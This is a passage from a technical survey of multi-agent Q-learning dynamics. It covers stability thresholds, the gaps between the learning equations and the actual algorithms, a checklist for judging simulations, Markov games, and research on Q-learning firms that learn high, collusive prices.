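Galla and Farmer argue that one can place any two-player game in their diagram, because its payoff table is a possible draw from the random ensemble. But real games may not be typical draws, because they tend to have few actions and their payoffs follow rules.

Simulations largely resolve the concern about the number of actions. In two-player games, Sanders and colleagues found that the unstable region grows with the number of actions and begins to level off at around 50. With five players and four actions each, play settled at a somewhat lower T than the theory predicts. The theory therefore overestimates the T needed for convergence in small games. For two players with two actions each, the formula gives T = 1.17, although the learning equations converge at every positive T. Small games also vary more around the average, so predictions for individual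 small games are less certain.

Many actions are not essential to complex behaviour either. Chan and Galla gave each player only two actions and a separate game with every other player. Let σ² be the variance of the advantage that one opponent's choice gives to one of a player's actions, multiplied by the number of opponents. If neither action is better on average, the boundary is

T = (1 + Γ)σ/2

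At Γ = −0.5 and σ = 1, the predicted boundary is T = 0.25. In a game with 100 players, everyone settled at 50:50 when T was 0.3, and play remained volatile when T was 0.1. For each setting on a wider grid, Chan and Galla ran 20 games of this size from 40 starting points each, for up to 50,000 steps. The results matched the predicted boundary well. Below it, volatile play occurred mostly for negative Γ and multiple fixed points mostly for positive Γ.

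Giving each player a random built-in advantage for one of its actions enlarged the stable region, because a player that nearly always uses its favourite action reacts little to the other players. Many real games have some actions that are better against most opponents, so the usual random games probably overstate how much exploration is needed for stability in those real games.

Other kinds of structure make instability more likely. For the three-action family and for rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties, the earlier formulas for the stability threshold simplify to

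T* = ½s√(1 + Γ)

where s is the geometric mean of the standard deviations of the two players' payoffs. (This form does not appear in the papers cited here.) In Shapley's game, s = 0.471 and Γ = −0.5, which gives the familiar 0.167.

In these games, the degree of competition and the size of the payoffs determine the threshold exactly. The threshold falls in proportion to the square root of 1 + Γ, whereas Chan and Galla's boundary falls in proportion to 1 + Γ. Moving from Γ = 0 to Γ = −0.99 therefore cuts the required exploration by 99% in their random games but by 90% in the cyclic ones. A designer who expects cyclic payoffs should allow extra exploration near the zero-sum class, where the random-game estimate is least reliable for such games.

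Galla and Farmer cite pooled experimental data suggesting that α/β ≈ 0.03 for people, far below their boundary for Γ = 0. They infer that people may learn in or near the chaotic region, but add that the experiments used games with few actions. The comparison also depends on how large the payoffs were. Likewise, a rough estimate of Γ is of little use to a designer using these formulas without an equally good estimate of the spread of payoffs, because doubling that spread doubles the T at the boundary.

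## Checking that the algorithm behaves as the equations say

The theorems and thresholds so far describe the Q-learning dynamics, which are equations in continuous time. The algorithm takes steps of finite size, usually updates only the value of the action just played, and learns from sampled rewards. Each of these differences can keep the players' strategies changing in a game where the equations converge.

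### Learning steps that are too large

Take matching pennies in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and let both agents update all their Q-values using expected rewards. Let u be the first player's Q-value for heads minus its Q-value for tails, and v the same for the second player. If the second player chooses heads with probability y, heads earns the first player 2(2y − 1) more than tails does. The softmax rule makes 2y − 1 equal to tanh(v/2T), so one round of learning gives

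new u = (1 − α)u + 2α tanh(v/2T)

new v = (1 − α)v − 2α tanh(u/2T)

Near the equilibrium both gaps are small, and tanh z is close to z. The update then multiplies the pair (u, v) by a matrix with eigenvalues 1 − α ± iα/T. Deviations die out only if these eigenvalues have size below 1:

(1 − α)² + α²/T² < 1, or equivalently T² > α/(2 − α)

The equations converge at every positive T because the game is exactly zero-sum, but in the code the equilibrium is stable only for T above 0.229 at α = 0.1, 0.071 at α = 0.01 and 0.022 at α = 0.001.

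Under the equations, play moves around the equilibrium along a curve that bends inwards. A discrete update moves in a straight line for a whole step, so it ends slightly outside the curve. Exploration pulls play back in, but if T is small, the turning is fast compared with this pull, and the outward error is larger than the correction. With α and T both at 0.1, iterating the two update equations leads to a lasting cycle of about 13 rounds, in which each player's probability of heads swings between less than 1% and more than 99%.

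Solving the condition for α gives α < 2T²/(1 + T²), so at low T the learning rate has to shrink with the square of the exploration rate. If an operator lowers T during training while keeping α/T fixed at a seemingly cautious 0.1, the equilibrium in this game becomes unstable once T falls below about 0.05.

The same check works for any game. If m ± iw is a pair of eigenvalues of the matrix M from the stability calculation, small deviations in that direction die out only if T is above m and

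α < 2T(T − m)/[(T − m)² + w²]

In Shapley's game, where m = 0.167 and w = 0.289, this requires α below 0.035 at T = 0.175. With α = 0.1, the stability threshold rises from 0.167 to 0.189. Step size matters most close to the threshold and in games where play rotates quickly, which includes most dense networks.

The remedy is to reduce the step size, α, and run proportionally more rounds to cover the same stretch of learning. A tenfold cut in α needs ten times as many rounds. If the motion then stops, the step size was causing it.

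### Did step size cause the failures in conflict networks?

Large learning steps may explain the failures to converge that Leonte and colleagues reported in conflict networks, and we can use the condition above to test whether α = 0.1 was large enough to cause them. In the equations, α only rescales time, as the paper notes, but in the code it also helps determine whether the equilibrium is stable.

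For a game equivalent to a zero-sum network game, every m is zero, and the condition becomes T > w√(α/(2 − α)) for the largest w. This w can be estimated from the payoffs, which the researchers drew by multiplying random numbers between −5 and 5 by each player's prize value, between 0 and 1. Suppose that all prize values are 0.5, play is close to uniform, and agents have two or three actions and d neighbours. Random-matrix theory then gives a w of roughly 1.4√d. At α = 0.1, the boundary would be at T ≈ 1 for 10 neighbours and T ≈ 2.3 for 50, both well inside the simulated range of 0.05 to 4.25. Uneven play would lower these estimates, and uneven prize values would raise them.

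Slow convergence is a poor alternative explanation. The researchers' test was strict: strategies had to vary by less than one part in 100,000 at the end of a run. But with α = 0.1 and runs of that length, a run approaching a stable equilibrium fails the test only if T is within about 2% of the boundary.

These estimates support step size as the cause, and a rerun with α = 0.01 and ten times as many rounds could settle the question. The boundary should drop to about a third of its original height. If it stayed where it was, the simulated games would have to differ from the published description.

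### When only the played action's value changes

Ordinary Q-learning updates the value of an action only when the agent plays it. On average, action i's value therefore changes by αxᵢ(rᵢ − Qᵢ) per round instead of α(rᵢ − Qᵢ). If the agent plays an action 1% of the time, its value changes on average at a hundredth of the speed assumed in the equations.

Frequency-adjusted Q-learning removes the difference by dividing the step by the action's probability, as in the algorithm Arslantas and colleagues studied. The rare action then gets few updates, but each is large. Leslie and Collins used this adjustment in their individual Q-learning, and Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls gave the method its current name in 2010. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (Donmez and Sayin, 2024) sets the step to the smaller of α/xᵢ and 1, which keeps each new value between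 the old value and the latest reward.

The version by Kaisers and Tuyls multiplies α by the smaller of β/xᵢ and 1, where β is a small constant. The values of all actions with probability above β then change at the same average rate, αβ. Below β the adjustment is only partial, so the value of a very rare action still lags, but capping the multiplier at 1 avoids huge steps based on a single sampled reward.

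How much the adjustment matters depends on the equilibrium. At a rest point without discounting, every Q-value equals its expected reward, so unequal update rates do not move it. If players choose uniformly among n actions there, all Q-values update equally often. Small deviations then behave as if the learning rate were α/n, and the stability thresholds for rock-paper-scissors and the three-action family still hold.

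If the equilibrium is not uniform, parts of the payoffs that don't affect the equations can destabilise the algorithm. In the earlier game of matching pennies with unequal stakes (9 or 1 for a match, 1 for a mismatch), at equilibrium with T = 1, the matching player chooses heads 89% of the time and the opponent chooses tails 69% of the time. We can add two bonuses that don't affect the equations: 20 to the matching player whenever the opponent plays tails, and 20 to the opponent whenever the matching player plays heads.

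These bonuses cancel out of the Q-learning dynamics, which still converge. But linearising the average changes in the four Q-values shows that, with ordinary updates and no discounting, the equilibrium is unstable however small α is. If the opponent plays tails a little more, both of the matching player's actions become more valuable. The player tries heads eight times as often as tails, so its Q-value for heads rises first and it chooses heads even more. That makes both of the opponent's actions more valuable, and the opponent's Q-value for tails rises first. Because each player is slower to update its rarer action, the two players' shifts reinforce each other.

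Frequency-adjusted Q-learning therefore converges in a game that passes the test for being zero-sum in disguise, but ordinary Q-learning does not always. The test ignores payoffs that depend only on the opponent's action, while ordinary Q-learning responds to them as long as its Q-values lag behind.

### Two million rounds of apparent cooperation

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show how long such a lag can last. They studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The game isn't competitive, but it has only two players with two actions each, and the equations predict that play converges. At T = 1, each player cooperates 23% of the time in the only QRE.

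The researchers kept the discount factor γ, which adds γ times the agent's highest Q-value to each reward. In a repeated game whose state never changes, this addition is the same for every action. It cancels in the equations because they update all values together, but in ordinary Q-learning only the value of the played action receives it.

With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, the equations settled within a few hundred rounds, but the algorithm did not. In one run, the players started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. They stayed in a seemingly steady, unequal state for about 70,000 rounds and then began to oscillate permanently. In another, they started at 0.9 and 0.7 and appeared to have learned mutual cooperation, but cooperation collapsed after about two million rounds and the same oscillations eventually followed.

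The softmax rule and the unequal updates together cause the delay. Defecting gives a higher payoff throughout, but mutual cooperation draws the value of cooperating towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the value of defecting is still near 1, an agent defects with a probability of about e⁻¹⁴, or roughly once in 1.2 million rounds. When it does, the value of defecting moves only 1% of the way to its correct level.

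The unequal state has a similar cause. One player almost always defects, so its value for cooperating is out of date, too low, and very slow to correct. Once that value has been corrected, the player cooperates more, which makes both of the other player's actions more rewarding. The other player mostly defects, so its value for defecting rises first and it nearly stops cooperating. This lowers the first player's rewards, and its value for defecting falls quickly because it is updated often, so the first player cooperates still more. The roles are now reversed, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

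To separate permanent behaviour from such delays, Goll and colleagues replaced each random update with its average, weighted by the probability of the action. This model has the same equilibrium strategies as the standard equations, but the equilibrium loses stability at γ ≈ 0.75, where a stable cycle appears. A direct calculation from their update rule puts the threshold at 0.746 and the new cycle's period at about 3,300 rounds. A high γ destabilises the equilibrium because the value of defecting, which is usually the highest, feeds back into itself, so errors in it fade at a rate proportional to 1 − γ.

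None of this contradicts Kianercy and Galstyan's two-by-two theorem, which rules out cycles for two log-odds moving in a plane. Ordinary Q-learning has four Q-values, and the two strategies alone are not enough to predict what happens next. Two agents may cooperate with the same probability but have Q-values at different levels, and so behave differently later. In four dimensions, trajectories can go around one another and a cycle is possible.

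Starting values matter for the same reason. Goll and colleagues found no long-lasting false equilibria when all Q-values started around 25, the highest value the rewards could sustain at γ = 0.8. When an action's Q-value starts high, it falls each time the agent plays that action, so the agent tries the others. The permanent oscillations still appeared at γ = 0.8, but at γ = 0 the runs settled around the equilibrium from either set of starting values.

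Another way to reduce the lag is batch learning, in which agents keep their strategies fixed for many rounds and then update each value from the average of its samples. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) derived equations for this approach. Goll and colleagues report that, in later tests, the equations matched the algorithm well for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones.

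### Learners that are not softmax

Many programmes use ε-greedy choice instead of softmax, choosing at random in a fraction ε of rounds. These learners switch behaviour abruptly, so the Q-learning dynamics do not apply to them.

Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, analysed ε-greedy Q-learners in two-by-two games as the learning steps become very small. In matching pennies, the learners converge to the mixed equilibrium. Their greedy actions cycle through the four outcomes, and exploration brings each player's two Q-values slightly closer together in every cycle.

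For an ε-greedy agent, convergence to a mixed strategy means that the share of rounds it spends on each action settles. The agent can only approximate a mixed strategy by switching between two actions with nearly equal values, so its strategy at any one moment never settles. A convergence test applied to the momentary strategy would therefore fail every such run.

The paper also describes competitive games in which ε-greedy learners never converge. In its Spoiled Child game, a parent chooses to spoil or punish, and a child chooses to behave or misbehave. Each cell lists the parent's payoff first.

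| | Behave | Misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil | 1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Punish | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The only equilibrium is mixed, with expected payoffs of 0.67 for the parent and 1.5 for the child. Both get more when the parent spoils and the child behaves. Whenever these are the two players' greedy actions, their values rise above the equilibrium level, until the child learns that misbehaving gives it a higher payoff and the parent responds by punishing. The rise undoes the previous cycle's progress toward equilibrium, so the cycling continues.

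Wunder and colleagues prove that this happens in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is mixed and which has an outcome both players prefer to that equilibrium. No zero-sum game has such an outcome. Spoiled Child does, but its cross-differences, 3 and −2, have opposite signs, so its equations are those of a rescaled zero-sum game. The Q-learning dynamics therefore converge in it at every positive T. Here too, the algorithm's behavior depends on payoffs that don't affect the equations.

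They also found chaotic play in a Prisoner's Dilemma at every learning rate, so reducing α would not remove it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect in a game where each player can give up c so that the other gains b. If ε is below 1 − √(c/b), learners with optimistic starting values can settle into mostly cooperating, with equal learned values for both actions, although defecting always earns more. With enough exploration, this false equilibrium disappears.

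Convergence results for ε-greedy learners usually require that best replies can escape any cycle. The method in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) converges if, from every combination of strategies, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium. The guarantee does not cover matching pennies, where best replies cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

Some programs combine the two rules. The Q-learners in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* pick a random move with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise use softmax with a temperature of 0.5. The random moves multiply an agent's response to its Q-values by 1 − ε. If all values update equally and the equilibrium is uniform, they multiply the stability threshold by the same factor, so ε = 0.1 lowers it from 0.167 to 0.150 in Shapley's game.

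### Steps that shrink over time

If the learning rate falls towards zero at a suitable speed, random errors average out and the algorithm eventually follows the equations. This result comes from stochastic approximation theory, which requires the learning rates to add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls, and their squares to add up to a finite number, so that the total noise stays limited. A learning rate of 1/k in round k meets both conditions.

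Donmez and Sayin use this approach to prove convergence for agents that see only their own sampled payoffs. They show that with frequency-adjusted updates, shrinking steps and a positive T, time-averaged actions converge to a QRE with probability 1 in any zero-sum network game, and each agent's Q-values approach the expected rewards against those averages. Since the QRE is unique in these games, current strategies converge as well. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) states the earlier two-player result of Leslie and Collins directly in terms of the Q-values.

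This is the strongest link between the theory and an algorithm that independent agents could run, but it describes only long-run behavior. With steps of 1/k, a million rounds produce as much learning as about 14/α rounds at a fixed step α, or only 1,400 rounds at α = 0.01. Donmez and Sayin simulated networks of four agents with three actions each at T = 0.25, for a million rounds. The distance to equilibrium shrank in all their settings, but most slowly when agents could not observe any opponent's actions. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) bounds the error after a finite number of rounds, for both constant and shrinking steps.

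Shrinking step sizes can also hide a cycle. Just below the stability threshold in Shapley's game, one full cycle takes about 3.6/α rounds at a fixed step size α. With a step size of 1/k in round k, each cycle therefore multiplies the number of rounds played so far by about 38. A run of a million rounds contains at most four cycles, and the last takes up about 97% of the run. Over the final 10,000 rounds, the probabilities change by less than 1%, small enough to pass the range and variance tests that Hussain and Belardinelli used. Plotting the strategies against the logarithm of the round number makes the cycle visible.

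### Noise that looks like a cycle

With a fixed α, sampled rewards keep disturbing the Q-values, so strategies never settle completely. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for ordinary Q-learning in matching pennies with payoffs of ±1. Near the equilibrium, each round adds a random shock of size α to the gap between a player's two values, while learning removes about α/2 of any deviation. These balance when the gap has a standard deviation of about √α. Converted to probabilities by the softmax rule, this gives

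standard deviation of the probability of heads ≈ √α/(4T)

At T = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the result is 8 percentage points, although the equilibrium is stable. Each disturbance spirals around the equilibrium as it fades, with a period of 4πT/α, or about 1,260 rounds. New disturbances arrive before the old ones die out, so the plot shows irregular waves with a fairly regular period, which are easy to mistake for a limit cycle.

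Increasing α to 0.01 brings the estimate to 25 points. That is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate, but it means play varies over much of its range.

These waves shrink with the square root of α, so halving them requires dividing α by four. Averaging rewards over batches also helps, and Geng and colleagues show that the noise in each update falls with the square root of the batch size. Frequency adjustment increases the noise, because it turns a few sampled rewards for rare actions into large updates.

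Noise can also change where play ends up. In a game with two stable equilibria, Geng and colleagues found that smaller batches made learners jump from one to the other sooner. Their game was cooperative, but the same could happen in a competitive game where a stable equilibrium and a stable cycle coexist. Sampled play might then alternate between long periods near the equilibrium and long periods of cycling, whereas a run with expected rewards would stay with whichever of the two it reached first.

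### A checklist for judging a simulation

Two reruns separate the possible reasons why softmax learners keep moving. The first uses expected rewards and updates every value in every round. The second keeps the original code but divides α by ten and runs ten times as many rounds.

| Cause of the motion | Expected rewards, all values updated | Original code, smaller α |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too large | Continues | Stops |
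| Rarely played actions lag behind | Stops | Continues |
| Sampling noise | Stops | Shrinks to about a third |
| The equations themselves cycle or are chaotic | Continues | Continues |

Several causes can act at once, so a mixed result calls for both changes together. Before accepting a report that Q-learning converged or failed to converge, a reader should go through these points:

1. Find out which values the code updates in each round. If it updates only the played action and does not adjust for frequency, convergence theorems for the equations do not automatically apply, even in a game that is zero-sum in disguise.
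2. Compare α with the limit 2T(T − m)/[(T − m)² + w²] for every eigenvalue of M. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, this means keeping α well below 2T².
3. Check the choice rule. For ε-greedy learners, look at how often they play each action over a window of rounds, and check whether some outcome pays both players more than the equilibrium.
4. Look for a discount factor. In a repeated game without changing states it has no effect on the equations, but it can make ordinary Q-learning oscillate.
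5. Plot all the Q-values as well as the strategies. If the value of a rarely played action is still drifting, or is far from the reward that action would earn now, an apparently settled strategy may not last.
6. Repeat the run with high and low starting Q-values that give the same starting strategies. The equations predict identical paths, so any lasting difference comes from the way the code updates its values.
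7. If α shrinks over time, add up the learning rates over the test window. A total far below 1 means that the agents had almost no opportunity to move, so steady strategies are weak evidence of convergence.
8. If rewards are sampled, compare the remaining fluctuations with √α/(4T) or a similar estimate for the game. Fluctuations of about that size are no evidence of a cycle.

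## Games with changing states and markets with competing prices

In a repeated normal-form game, every round has the same payoffs. In many competitive settings, an action also changes what the agents face next. For example, a price cut may provoke a rival into cutting its own price. The standard model of such settings is a Markov game. In each round, the agents see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

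An agent now has to learn a value for every action in every state, and that value includes the future:

Q(s, i) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

As before, γ is the discount factor. In each state the agents in effect play a normal-form game, the stage game, whose payoffs are these Q-values. But the value of the next state depends on how the agents will play there, so the payoffs of the stage game change as they learn. The convergence theorems for repeated games assume fixed payoffs, so they don't apply directly.

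### Two learning speeds in zero-sum games

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, solve this problem for two players by having each agent learn at two speeds. An agent sees only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. It keeps a value q for each action in each state and a separate value v for each state. Suppose it plays action i in state s with probability xᵢ, receives r and arrives in state s′. It then updates

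q(s, i) ← q(s, i) + min(1, α/xᵢ) × [r + γv(s′) − q(s, i)]

v(s) ← v(s) + β[Σⱼ xⱼq(s, j) − v(s)]

Dividing by xᵢ is the frequency adjustment of Leslie and Collins. Ordinary Q-learning has no separate v and instead uses the highest current Q-value in the next state. This feedback can cause oscillations even in a game with one state.

Both step sizes shrink over time, but β shrinks faster than α. The state values therefore barely move while the action values adjust, so each agent faces an almost fixed stage game for long enough to learn how its opponent currently plays. The slow update then adjusts the state values to reflect what the agents have learned.

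The stage game isn't zero-sum at first, because the two agents keep separate value estimates that need not sum to zero. Their rewards do sum to zero, so their stage-game payoffs add up to only γ times the sum of their estimates for the next state. The slow update pulls the sum of their estimates for the current state towards this smaller amount. As this repeats across all states, the sums approach zero and the stage games become zero-sum.

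The theorem requires that the agents can get from any state to any other. A state that play can never leave would prevent them from learning about the rest. If the exploration rate T falls to a positive limit, the value estimates end up within a fixed distance of the equilibrium values. If T falls to zero slowly enough, and the agents keep reaching every state whatever they do, the estimates converge to the equilibrium values exactly. The theorem covers only weighted time averages of the strategies, so it doesn't establish their last-iterate convergence.

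The guaranteed distance can be large. With n₁ and n₂ actions, it is at least

T × ln(n₁n₂) × (3 − γ)/(1 − γ)²

With three actions per player, γ = 0.6 and T = 0.1, the formula gives 3.3, although rewards between −1 and 1 keep the true values between −2.5 and 2.5. Sayin and colleagues simulated a game of this size with five states and lowered T to 0.0002, where the formula gives 0.007. Over 20 runs, the value estimates came close to the equilibrium values.

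The two speeds also separate slowly. In the simulation, α was c^−0.9 and β was 1/c after c visits to a state, so after a million visits the state values were still updating a quarter as fast as the action values.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) raises the question of whether its method could provide one, and cites a rate of k^(−1/3) after k steps for a policy-gradient method in zero-sum Markov games. At that rate, cutting the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* gives finite-time bounds, but for a related algorithm.

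Some other methods guarantee last-iterate convergence. Sayin and colleagues point to a 2021 method by Wei and co-authors that uses optimistic gradient steps and has a guaranteed convergence rate. But agents that use it to learn from samples must coordinate to play several rounds between updates. The 2026 paper *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* addresses the harder case of learning from sampled payoffs.

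### Why the argument fails outside zero-sum games

A zero-sum stage game has a single value, and changing every payoff by at most d changes that value by at most d. Errors in the agents' estimates of future value therefore shrink by a factor of γ, the discount factor, each time the agents use those estimates to compute values one round earlier. Outside the zero-sum class, a tiny change in one player's payoffs can greatly change another player's value.

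*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives an example with two states. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2. The player choosing can either keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other one. The discount factor is 3/4. The table shows this game next to a second one with slightly different rewards, with player 1's number first in each cell.

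| Choice | Rewards, original game | Rewards, second game | Equilibrium Q-values, both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

Each game has one stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which a player's strategy depends only on the state. In the original game, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. In the second game, both send with probability 1/2. Yet the Q-values are identical. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a partner. (The second game in the table is a worked example, not one from their paper.)

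At equilibrium, player 1 is indifferent between keeping and sending because both are worth 4 to it, but player 2 gets either 4 or 6 depending on which one player 1 chooses. Even a tiny change in player 1's values can therefore change its choice and move player 2's value by up to 2. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where a choice that doesn't affect one player's value doesn't affect the other's either.

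The theorem is about value iteration, which computes Q-values for all players and then derives strategies from them, so it does not show that independent Q-learners must fail. A softmax learner with positive T plays two actions unequally only when their Q-values differ. For player 1 to send with probability 2/3, its Q-value for sending must be T ln 2 higher than its Q-value for keeping. At T = 0.01 that is a gap of 0.007 between values of about 4, so small errors in the Q-values lead to large errors in the strategy.

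Value iteration on the original game never converges. When all values start at zero, it soon repeats a sequence of five pairs of choices. In order of play, both players would keep for two rounds, then only player 2 would send, then both would send, then only player 1 would send. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium, meaning that if both players follow the sequence by a shared clock, neither gains by deviating at any point.

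They also tested value iteration on random games in which both players act in every state. In 26% of games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight variants reached a stationary equilibrium. One variant reached a stationary or cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) report in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* that minimax-Q provably converges in zero-sum Markov games, while Nash-Q and correlated-Q had converged only in experiments on a set of general-sum test games.

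A recent result suggests that independent learners cannot always avoid the difficulty by settling for a weaker equilibrium. In a normal-form game, the average play of agents whose regret vanishes approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to another strategy. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, prove that when a game has changing states and arbitrary payoffs, no polynomial-time method lets independent learners compute such an equilibrium to high accuracy, whatever the fixed discount factor. The proof assumes that a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria takes nearly exponential time.

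They also give an algorithm that gets there more slowly, using a form of mirror descent rather than Q-learning. Its error after K episodes of H rounds each is of order K^(−3/(3H+1)), so halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H = 1 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10. With discounting, the agents can ignore the distant future, which keeps the time needed well below exponential. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so a particular market or contest may still be easy.

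### Restoring convergence with cautious agents

Convergence returns if each stage game has a unique equilibrium that changes only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. Zhang and Mazumdar get both properties by changing the agents' objectives. Each player prefers more random strategies, as in a quantal response equilibrium. Each also judges a strategy by how it would do if the opponent departed from its actual play, with a penalty limiting how large a departure the player considers. If the preference for randomness and the concern about departures are both strong enough, every stage game has a single equilibrium whatever the rewards are.

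The future must also matter little enough. Let m measure how strongly the preferences and the penalty curve, and L how steeply the penalty can rise as the opponent's strategy changes. The theorem requires

γ ≤ m/(m + 2L(√n₁ + √n₂))

Making the penalty curve more strongly also makes it steeper, so m cannot be large compared with L. For any penalty that is zero when the opponent plays as expected, m is at most L√2. The condition then limits γ to at most 0.2 when each player has two actions and 0.17 when each has three. These limits are not in the paper. The printed theorem also requires the penalty to satisfy the triangle inequality, which no strongly curved penalty of this kind can do, but the proof works without that requirement. An agent with γ = 0.2 gives a reward two rounds away only 4% of the weight of one now, so the guarantee is of little use for patient agents.

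The algorithm also requires more information than independent learners have. Each update uses the true probabilities of the next state and solves a stage game using both players' Q-values for every pair of actions. The algorithm is better seen as a way to compute an equilibrium than as a prediction of what independent learners will do.

### Firms that learn to set prices

Pricing is the best-studied case of independent Q-learners in competition that isn't zero-sum. Each firm wants to take customers from its rivals, but all earn more when prices are high.

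*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms selling similar products at a unit cost of 1. The single-round equilibrium price is about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. Each firm chooses among 15 prices and sees both prices from the previous round, which makes 225 states and 3,375 Q-values per firm. The discount factor is 0.95. The firms use ε-greedy choice, and the probability of choosing a random price starts at 1 and decays exponentially.

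The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, running 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as converged once neither firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions converged, taking 850,000 rounds on average when the learning rate and exploration speed were in the middle of their ranges.

Prices were almost always above the one-round equilibrium and rarely as high as the monopoly price. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90%, on a scale where 0% is the one-round equilibrium profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The table breaks down one representative setting. Its last column gives the share of sessions in which each firm's strategy was a best response to the other's along the path of play.

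| Prices after convergence | Share of sessions | Average profit gain | Best responses by both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64.3% | 86% | 67% |
| Cycle of two rounds | 23.8% | 85% | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 11.9% | 79% | 2.5% |

Calvano and colleagues tested why neither firm undercut the other by forcing one to cut its price for a single round. The rival then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the firms had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level. The average profit gain also fell as the number of firms rose, from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

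These results depend on a very long learning period. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to what the firm is trying to maximise. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, while learning takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open issue but add that prices start to rise much earlier. A discount factor of 0.95 per round would also be implausibly low for a firm whose software reprices every few minutes, so the objection applies more to the simulated firms than to the possibility of collusion.

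### Price cycles when firms take turns

In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had two Q-learning firms take turns setting prices, reasoning that competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same moment. Each price lasts two rounds, and each firm chooses its price based on its rival's current price.

With only a few possible prices, the firms often settled on a high price and punished departures from it. With more possible prices, they increasingly settled into Edgeworth cycles, in which the firms undercut each other step by step until the price is low, then one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. Average prices over the cycle were above the competitive level. The cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one firm could usually have earned more by changing its strategy.

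A finer set of prices probably favours cycles because a firm can undercut its rival without giving up much of its margin. With a few widely spaced prices, it has to give up a large part. Klein notes that petrol prices often follow the same pattern of slow falls and sudden jumps. Cycles are compatible with high average prices, so constantly moving prices do not rule out collusion.

### How a price locks in

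*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) derives conditions under which Q-learning firms keep charging a high price once they stop experimenting. Suppose both firms charged the high price last round, and each firm's highest Q-value is for charging it again. Both repeat it, so the state stays the same, and each firm updates only the Q-value of that price. With a profit of π per round, that value moves towards π/(1 − γ). If π/(1 − γ) is also above the stored Q-values of all the other prices, both firms keep charging the high price indefinitely, because those other values never change.

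Those stored values may be wrong. Chica and colleagues consider firms that start with every Q-value at zero and explore by softmax. By chance, all the firms may charge the high price in every round of exploration. They then never learn that undercutting is profitable, and they keep charging the high price without any threat of punishment. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so luck during exploration can decide which price lasts.

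The paper's lower bound on this probability is positive but can be tiny. With two firms and 15 prices, the chance that both choose a given price in the first round alone is 1 in 225. The bound shows that lock-in by accident is possible, but doesn't estimate how often it happens. High prices locked in this way also differ from those Calvano and colleagues found, where firms punished price cuts. If neither firm would punish a cut, a high price survives only because neither tries a lower one, and a single well-timed experiment could end it.

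### A cycle in prices is not a failure to learn

In the representative setting, nearly all sessions converged, yet 36% ended in a price cycle. Both are possible because a strategy here is a rule that maps the last prices to the next price, and a fixed rule can produce changing prices. Each firm can also infer its place in the cycle from last round's prices, which therefore serve the same purpose as the shared clock in a cyclic equilibrium.

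To tell the two apart, a researcher can save the learned strategies, switch off learning and exploration, and let the firms play. With 225 states and no randomness, prices must start to repeat within 225 rounds, so any pattern that appears comes from the strategies. The researcher can then switch learning back on and compare the preferred price in every state at widely spaced times. If these preferred prices keep changing, the agents have not settled, even if the prices they actually charge look steady. For softmax learners, the comparison should use the probability of each price in each state instead.

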